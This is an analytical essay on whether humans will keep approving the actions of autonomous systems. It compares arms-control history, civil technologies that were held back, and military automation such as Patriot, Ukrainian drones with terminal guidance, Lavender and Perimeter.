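Software that acts without approval is easier to spread than any weapon in the table. A state that wants a nuclear bomb has to enrich uranium, but a state that has a working targeting program can copy it for almost nothing. Biological weapons are the closest comparison, since a pathogen also reproduces itself, small laboratories can hide the work, and the equipment has civilian uses. But the two differ in military value. Many commanders doubted that germs would be useful in battle, whereas a drone that can still find its target when the enemy jams its radio link solves a problem commanders face every day.

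"No AI" is also a much less workable rule than "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a late nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrialisation, and expect that states could agree at most on limits for particular uses. A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would be one such limit.

Such a rule resembles the one for submarines. Armies can keep the weapon but must use it more slowly and at greater risk, and the disadvantage of obeying is greatest in the middle of a battle. An air-defence crew facing a hundred missiles is in a similar position to a submarine captain who has to surface beside an armed ship.

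The mine treaty is a more hopeful comparison, because it bans mines that the victim sets off but not similar devices that a soldier fires on command. It allows a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, when a soldier triggers it, but bans it when a tripwire does. So states were able to agree that a person must make the final decision to fire, and most of them kept to that for years. But a tripwire leaves physical evidence, and a soldier has to be on the spot to convert a Claymore. A software setting could remove human approval from thousands of drones at once, without six months' notice or a new factory that a neighbour could see.

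Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. A drone that needs human approval to attack looks the same as one that doesn't, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors had left. They suggest restricting features that outsiders can see instead, for example by banning all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not only those with nuclear warheads. But armies would have to give up human-controlled drones too, which would make the agreement much less attractive to sign.

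Advanced computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* expresses cautious optimism about verifying limits on AI development that requires enormous computing power. Such limits might control who can train the most capable models, but they would do little to show whether someone who already has a model keeps a person in charge of it. This is because running a model can take far less hardware than training it, and counting chips does not show who approves the model's actions.

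Retaliation would also be harder to rely on. Soldiers under a gas attack soon know that the enemy has broken the rule, and their side can answer in kind, but those under a drone attack can't tell whether a person approved it. Their commanders might remove human approval from their own drones on suspicion alone, even if the suspicion was wrong.

In November 2026, American and Russian opposition prevented a UN conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A treaty might still start without the major powers, as the mine ban did. Wan and colleagues had already recommended this, because the UN talks require consensus and the states most active in developing such weapons were blocking it. Their model is the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, for which willing states set a deadline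 and allowed majority votes. That ban drew 111 signatories, but Russia and Ukraine did not sign, and both have used cluster munitions. A similar treaty could establish a norm, but it would be weakest among states that border a heavily armed non-member, where the mine ban has just lost five members.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force a state to comply with an arms control agreement, so states rely mostly on each other's willingness to reciprocate. A company such as a hospital or a bank, by contrast, answers to a government that can demand its records, fine it or close it, and its competitors answer to the same government. The history of weapons is therefore better evidence of how armies will use autonomous agents than of how far a government can restrain the firms within its borders.

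## Civil technologies that were held back

Civil technologies may be a better guide than weapons to what firms will do with AI agents, because governments can enforce rules on firms. The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue but held back from because of the danger to others. In its series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

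### What the resisters gave up

The most discussed form of geoengineering is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger estimated that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

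Outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering remained blocked. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and government funders rarely paid for research on it. When someone proposed an experiment, environmental groups campaigned against it, together with indigenous groups where possible. Researchers had planned two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither had happened by 2023. Governments lack evidence that the method is safe partly because its opponents have stopped the research that could provide it. Heninger thinks the risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. The Royal Society was more cautious, calling the technology risky and no substitute for cutting emissions, according to E&E News' *UK science academy sees promise in solar geoengineering*.

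In the United States, opponents of nuclear power stopped some local projects but could not defeat the industry nationally. Regulators did more to stop it by tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. To estimate the loss, AI Impacts supposed that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal. Each year, that would be worth $16 billion, at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, and would prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution.

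The $20 saving is a guess about what reactors would cost under different rules. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead of coal, it would save about 2,000 lives but hardly any money. Other countries made their choices more openly. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected new ones in 2011. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion.

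In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers wait for volunteers to catch the disease naturally. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so the trial needs fewer people and can finish in two months, compared with four for the main Covid-19 vaccine trials. AI Impacts spread the total cost of the pandemic evenly over 25 months and calculated that gaining two months could have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 lives. A comparison of deaths before and after vaccination suggested only 20,000 lives saved.

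Both figures assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. Yet Heninger puts the fastest preparation, which includes producing the virus and finding a suitable dose, at eight months. Counting from January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have lasted until November, when Pfizer reported the results of its ordinary trial. A challenge trial would have been faster only if researchers had taken shortcuts that put volunteers at greater risk. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) also casts doubt on whether such trials would have produced vaccines sooner.

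### Who would have collected the gains

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from the three studies and raised a larger doubt about whether any single actor could have captured the value at stake. Heninger estimates, for example, that geoengineering would bring a large country a net gain of about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building levees, and an oil company would gain little after the public backlash. Similarly, an electricity company earns nothing from the lung disease that a nuclear plant prevents.

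If nobody could have profited from a technology, failing to use it is closer to non-adoption than to restraint. The vaccine case is a stronger example of restraint in this respect, because Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by launching two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, since demand for the vaccines was not changing quickly. But the companies needed permission from ethics committees and regulators to run challenge trials, so we can learn little from the episode about how cautious firms are when the choice is theirs.

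The incentive to deploy AI agents is more direct. A bank that uses agents instead of people to approve loans saves the wages, whatever happens to the rest of society. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A reader who replied to Heninger's essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that politicians will find it harder to support strict rules because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and may recover its costs a few years later.

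### Gene splicing and edited babies

Biologists have sometimes held back from their own experiments. By 1974 they could splice DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of this work, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter safety rules for those judged riskier. Some experiments required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

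The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and could withhold grants from researchers who ignored them. It relaxed the rules over the following years as experience eased the original fears. The signers of the letter showed restraint by giving up experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do, but the sacrifice was small. The pause lasted about seven months, and no company was yet selling products made with the technique.

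Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo and of any descendants, has faced a longer prohibition. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Many countries had already banned it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan.

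Some foreign scientists had known about He's plans and raised no public alarm, so the norm failed to prevent the first violation. The punishment may have deterred others. The only later confirmed birth came from He's own project. The prohibition counts as fairly successful because each violation harms only a few people. Korzekwa warns that if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still not be enough.

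### Warnings about mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would also be dangerous after a single violation. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that antibiotics and natural predators might not stop it. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

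In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded several million dollars to a team that planned to make mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that members of that team, including the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, changed their minds and helped to write the warning against mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health.

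*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had put one in place. Scientists know of no group trying to build a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

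Researchers disagree about the steps that lead towards a mirror bacterium. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in cells, could help to manufacture drugs but would also bring a living mirror cell closer. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, wants the limit set well short of the bacterium, because if it were set just before the point of disaster, even a small breach would put everyone at risk. Some scientists doubt that there is a disaster to prevent. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weak. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biologist Andrew Ellington compared the warning to banning the transistor out of fear of cybercrime decades later.

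So far, scientists have given up little by holding back. Oehm himself calls mirror bacteria "not very useful", and nobody could build one today. Restraint would be harder if mirror ribosomes became profitable or a rival state started work on them. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States approach China now, because an effort limited to American allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent.

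### How the restraint worked

Professional norms worked best when a field was small and the scientists in it controlled the grants and reputations that others needed. Norms in a small field also depend heavily on a few people, so one of them can break a taboo, as Crutzen did with geoengineering. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where many researchers have already built careers. The people who deploy agents may be easier to influence, at least in medicine, where doctors can lose their licences. No comparable profession oversees online shops that let agents spend money.

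Regulators held technologies back partly because people blame regulators for harm but seldom for delay. Heninger describes this asymmetry in institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. A board becomes notorious for approving a harmful study but gets almost no credit for approving one that leads to a great discovery. Suppose an AI agent would prevent 50 deaths from missed medication and cause five through wrong prescriptions. A regulator that expects blame for the five deaths and no credit for preventing the 50 will refuse permission.

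This caution can withstand political pressure. Heninger notes that the US Food and Drug Administration and Pfizer resisted demands to approve a Covid vaccine before the 2020 election. But whether it prevails depends on which body decides. Utah's licensing board failed to stop the Doctronic trial, and the AI office that runs the programme can expect some credit if the trial succeeds.

Accidents strengthened several of these barriers, but not in proportion to the deaths they caused. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to abandon nuclear power. Coal smoke kills far more people and has provoked no comparable reaction. If the public reacts to AI in the same way, one spectacular failure by an agent might lead to a ban, while people might not notice if agents caused a small rise in deaths across thousands of clinics.

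Stopping deployment also slowed development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them, until about 1970, when rules and opposition began to raise costs. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, so nuclear power stayed expensive. A ban on autonomous agents in hospitals would probably have a weaker effect, because developers could keep improving the same models by using them to write software. But it would still prevent hospitals from collecting evidence on whether agents are safe with patients, the same problem that holds back geoengineering.

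### Delay and permanent restraint

Most of these barriers delayed a technology or limited its use, and few have lasted long enough to call permanent:

| What people held back from | Main barrier | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Agreement among scientists | About seven months, then rules |
| Publishing on geoengineering | Taboo among scientists | Until 2006 |
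| New nuclear reactors in the US | Regulation and cost | About 35 years with almost no new construction |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Ethics committees and regulators | Until after the first vaccines |
| Babies from edited embryos | Norms and national laws | One known offender, in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody can make them | No test yet |

Nuclear power was held back for decades, but demand from wealthy AI companies and rivalry with China may be ending that restraint. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, which opposes the industry's current revival, argues that the revival almost exclusively serves AI companies' demand for electricity. The institute says that supporters use the idea of an AI race with China to justify discarding old safety limits.

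A forecast about AI agents therefore needs a date. The prediction that doctors will still approve every AI prescription in 2030 requires only a delay, and history has many examples of those. There is far less precedent for the prediction that doctors will always approve them.

### What a list of cases can establish

AI Impacts' *resisted technological temptations project* looked for possible examples by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, and then picked promising ones. Resistance succeeded in all three cases, but because the technologies were chosen for having faced resistance, the studies can show how it works and not how often it succeeds.

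Maas, whose count of abandoned nuclear weapons programmes appeared earlier, has also collected about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need much further analysis. They are enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful. But like the shorter list, this one doesn't show how often people hold back. Estimating that would also require a list of the technologies people were tempted to build and did, which nobody has made.

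Some of the candidates are doubtful too. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that apparently nobody thought of for five thousand years before it appeared in 1733. He also includes mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In neither case did people hold back because the technology was dangerous. He attributes the early decline of electric cars to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are at least as plausible an explanation. AI Impacts' list of uninvestigated cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes airships, which aeroplanes may simply have outcompeted.

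Maas points out that errors can also run the other way. Historians remember the weapons that armies built, while a project that officials quietly dropped may leave no public record. Later writers may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The true number of cases could therefore be higher or lower than 160. With invented figures for the missing count, the share of temptations that people resisted would be:

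| Real cases of restraint | If people gave in 200 times | If people gave in 2,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17% | 2% |
| 160 | 44% | 7% |
| 320 | 62% | 14% |

Leaving out cases where restraint failed can also mislead us about what causes it. Leaded petrol went back on sale in the US despite an accident, expert warnings and a voluntary pause. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to a lead additive for petrol, and public health experts warned that leaded petrol would poison the wider population. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, and the US Surgeon General held a conference, much as Berg's colleagues would at Asilomar 50 years later. An official committee then found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and Americans burned leaded petrol for decades.

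The successes may not be independent either. Berg's letter and the law that established American review boards both date from 1974, and nuclear regulation tightened in the same decade. Unusual public suspicion of new technology could have contributed to all three, which would make them weaker evidence than three unrelated examples.

A better study would first list technologies that contemporaries considered both profitable and dangerous, then look up what happened to each. Comparing places that faced the same choice also helps. France produces about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy rejected it, so the technology alone can't explain the outcome. Heninger notes that France adopted its nuclear plan without public or parliamentary debate, whereas Italians voted by referendum. The two countries differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that referendums cause restraint.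 Researchers could similarly compare AI prescribing in Utah and in states that have not waived their rules. They should record the states where doctors lose their role as carefully as those where doctors keep it.

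## How far militaries have automated the use of force

Armed forces automated the final decision to fire some weapons long before modern AI. Since 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles and aircraft. In its automatic mode, Phalanx searches for targets, identifies the ones that threaten the ship, aims and fires. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's effective range of roughly 1,500 metres in five seconds. A sailor can switch the gun off but has almost no chance of stopping a particular burst, so Phalanx is fully autonomous in this mode.

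Patriot, the American army's main air-defence missile, has an automatic mode. Israel's Trophy system protects tanks by firing at incoming rockets faster than the crew could react. Scharre has counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that fire automatically under human supervision.

A few weapons search for their own targets. Israel developed the Harpy, a small drone with a warhead, in the 1980s and later sold it to China, India and others. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It can circle for a few hours, and if it detects a radar signal of a type in its memory, it dives on the source without anyone choosing that particular radar or confirming the attack.

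Militaries have never treated human approval of each shot as essential. They first gave it up where people were too slow to be useful and the target was easy for a machine to recognise. Few civilian aircraft fly towards a warship at 300 metres a second, and a machine can identify an air-defence radar by its transmissions. A commander also decides when and where to switch on such a weapon. For weapons, the question to forecast is therefore whether militaries will extend this practice to targets that are harder to recognise, such as people and vehicles, and to larger areas and longer periods.

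### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked a working link to its headquarters, which might have recognised the aircraft.

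On 2 April another battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, so it could not fire. When an officer ordered the launchers readied, the system fired at once and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot had fired at a third Patriot battery after the plane's instruments warned of a hostile radar. The shot hit the battery's radar but hurt no one.

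Soldiers approved the first of these shots, which brought down the Tornado, but nobody approved the second. The soldiers had little information beyond the computer's mistaken label, so their approval added no protection. A working link to headquarters would probably have helped more than approval from a second person.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the army had relied too heavily on Patriot's automation. The board called for more control by operators and better ways of identifying friendly aircraft. The army revised its procedures and training but kept the automatic mode, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to deliberate much. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in 2017 that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely requires them to step in, and that the army still wasn't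 preparing its crews well enough to do it. Friendly fire gave the army the selfish reason to be careful that Scharre and Horowitz describe, and the army responded by trying to make the automation safer.

### What American policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Scharre helped draft the first version, and Horowitz oversaw the update.

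The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a human in the loop. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American officials deliberately avoid setting a single threshold. In their view, a system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition circling over a city.

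Most of the directive concerns procedure. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and lawyers must review it. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Defences such as Phalanx and Patriot are exempt from this senior review, as are weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

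It is hard to tell how much the directive restrains anyone. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether officials were assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon under the directive. Officials have not announced that they refused any such weapon, so the United States may lack autonomous attack drones for reasons other than restraint.

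Bajak also reported that scientists, industry experts and officials widely agreed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. The Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles in two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Production and software problems explain the shortfall at least as well as caution does.

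The directive was still Pentagon policy in mid-2026 and had also gained a role outside the Pentagon. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI reached an agreement that, according to the Lieber Institute, referred to existing policy on human control. But a defence secretary can rewrite the directive without congressional approval, much as Hegseth changed American policy on landmines with a memo.

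### A new command and an unfinished bill

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. The command would begin operating on 1 October 2027 under an internal memo of 30 November, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Setting up a new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

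The command's name suggests more autonomy than its stated mission, which is to build large numbers of cheap "unmanned" systems and win "the cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. An unmanned drone can still have a pilot on the ground. However, a force that wants to fly thousands of drones at once will struggle to find a pilot for each, so the plan creates demand for autonomy even though it does not call for removing human approval.

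Congress considered some limits in the same year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons to its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- The directive's review process, and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", would become law.
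- Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.
- Each system would have to record which targets it chose and why.
- The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses.
- No one could use autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Republicans on the committee accepted this text, which came largely from a Democratic bill. The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigned the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

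These limits had not become law by early December. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text for the bill, and the House released its own version. The two versions still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither version binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same bill and the president signs it. Congress also wants more autonomy in some areas. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one section on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed boats and another on autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones.

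The requirement that operators be able to intervene would be the hardest of the June proposals to meet, because they would need a communication link to the weapon, which operators in Ukraine often don't have.

### Drones that lose their link

Both armies in Ukraine attack with small drones that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Soldiers put jammers near the things they want to protect, so jamming often blocks the drone's radio signal in the last few hundred metres. The signal can also fail when a drone drops behind a hill or trees. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a London research group, estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming.

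Terminal guidance is one way to let a drone finish an attack after losing its radio link. The pilot flies the drone to within a few hundred metres of a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the marked shape across video frames and steers towards it. A person has chosen the target, as with a self-guiding air-to-air missile. But once the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack if, for instance, a civilian walks into view.

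Automating target selection is a larger step. Soldiers send the drone to an area, and its software searches for objects that look like tanks or people and selects which one to hit. Press reports call both kinds "AI drones" or "autonomous drones", which makes the difference easy to miss.

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the machine decides | Can a person stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
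| Phalanx in automatic mode | When to switch it on | Which incoming object to shoot, and when | Rarely |
| Harpy | The area and the types of radar | Which radar to attack | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Which vehicle or position to attack | How to steer the last few hundred metres | Only while the link works |
| Drone with target selection | The area and the kinds of target | Which object to attack | Only while the link works |

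The evidence for terminal guidance is good, since Ukrainian forces buy the equipment in quantity and several companies sell it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones in total. In 2025 the Pentagon paid Auterion to supply another 33,000 guidance kits. Ukraine's security service has also described a related method. It said that when it attacked Russian bombers at their bases in June 2025, some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route to targets that people had picked beforehand.

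Reports that drones have selected their own targets are harder to confirm. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks with no operator involved, but Saker sells drones and has a commercial interest in the claim. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets with an onboard Nvidia computer. Engineers who take apart a captured drone can learn what it is able to do, but not whether a pilot was steering when it struck. Video of a strike usually doesn't show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

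An earlier report from Libya had the same weakness. In 2021 a UN panel said the first attack by an autonomous drone might already have happened there (The National, 2021). The panel wrote that the drones' makers had programmed them to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that any of them had selected a human target.

This helps to explain why well-informed organisations seem to disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says "Autonomous weapons are here". *Killer robots* (2026), by the broadcaster NPR, says humans remain "in control for now", if very remotely, in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The ICRC counts any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, which includes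 Phalanx and the Harpy. NPR was describing the attack drones now killing civilians. Both can be right, because armies have long used autonomous weapons against missiles and radars, but there is still little independent evidence that drones routinely choose people to kill.

### How jamming removes the pilot

Terminal guidance pays for itself even if it raises a drone's hit rate only slightly. Suppose a drone costs $500 and one in five hits its target, so each hit costs $2,500. A guidance module adds $100 per drone. Makers have advertised success rates of 70% or more, which would cut the cost of a hit to about $860 or less. The module would break even at a rate of just 24%, so an army could justify buying it even if it doubted the makers' claims.

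Drones can come to select their own targets without any general deciding that they should. This can happen through a series of changes that each restore something jamming took away. Engineers first write software that holds the drone's course when the signal drops, and later add the ability to follow a vehicle the pilot has marked. Smoke may hide that vehicle for a second, so they train the software to recognise vehicles and find it again. The software might then find a different vehicle, and the drone has begun to select targets, although everyone involved only wanted it to keep to the pilot's choice.

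Jamming cuts off human control of a drone, so the commander must choose between a drone that finishes the attack alone and one that crashes. In the racing models described in earlier sections, companies or states instead weigh caution against speed. The 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09 required drones whose targets a person selects to be designed so that they would not choose new targets after losing contact. That rule permits terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself to a target a person has already selected, but it binds only the United States.

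Jamming has also led armies to use drones that keep a human pilot in control. Since 2024 both sides have flown large numbers of drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre, often for 10 or 20 kilometres. Jammers can't block the signal in a fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range. Even so, the armies under the greatest pressure to automate adopted it, because pilots were better than the available software at finding targets and telling friend from foe, which is difficult when both sides use Soviet-designed tanks. Their choice reflects the limits of the software more than restraint, and it may change when the software improves.

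### Approval in twenty seconds

In Gaza, Israel used an AI system called Lavender to suggest people as targets, and officers approved the strikes. According to the Lieber Institute, Lavender produced tens of thousands of names early in the war that began in October 2023. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although the system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military has disputed this description and said that Lavender is a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence.

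If the reported figures are right, one officer could approve 30,000 names in about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, and around 3,000 of them would be mistakes. Humans still approved the names, but their approval had become nominal because the software produced names faster than officers could investigate them and because commanders wanted more strikes. A rule requiring human approval would therefore have changed nothing, while a rule setting a minimum time or amount of evidence for each strike might have made a difference but would also have slowed the bombing.

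The American directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment is flexible. The Lieber Institute's writers see some advantage in that flexibility, but warn that in a long war with many targets, such judgment can quickly become oversight in name only. They suggest minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

Governments have been much more reluctant to automate nuclear launch, even when they had a reason to. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they could order retaliation. Soviet planners considered a system that would retaliate with no human involvement, but according to officers who spoke after the Cold War, the military leadership rejected it. The system they built, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. By these accounts, it worked in steps:

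1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military high command still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

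Officers were Perimeter's last safeguard, although the name Western writers often give it, the "Dead Hand", suggests that it needed nobody. The safeguard was fragile because the officers would have had standing orders and known little beyond what the sensors showed. Perimeter may have made war by mistake less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was false. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

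The Soviet decision against full automation is better evidence of restraint than most cases in this field, because full automation would have served the system's purpose by making retaliation more certain. But a mistaken launch would have destroyed the Soviet Union along with its enemy. Soviet leaders would have borne nearly all the harm themselves, so the incentive argument predicts their caution.

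In November 2024, meeting in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. This was the first such statement by the United States and China together, but it isn't a treaty, it does not provide for inspections, and Russia did not join it. Neither president gave up much, because a leader who controls nuclear weapons has little wish to let software make that decision.

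American law is weaker than the statement might suggest. The defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That policy guides officials, but breaking it is not a crime. Members of both parties proposed an outright ban in 2023, and the Senate committee's June 2026 draft revived the proposal. The draft covers the decision to launch. As the Arms Control Association notes, it would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. Even if a human gives the launch order, that person may be poorly informed. A president with ten minutes to decide would depend on reports from warning systems, and AI may increasingly filter those reports.

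### What the UN conference decided

The proposed rules for other weapons are moving much more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they banned blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. According to a United Nations transcript, the convention's expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. The report gave negotiators a text to start from, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work.

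The members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding treaty within one year (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*). Around 100 supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

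Early on 21 November the members reached a compromise. Over the next two years, they will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding or what it will contain. Because the process still requires consensus, the states that weakened this decision can also block the instrument.

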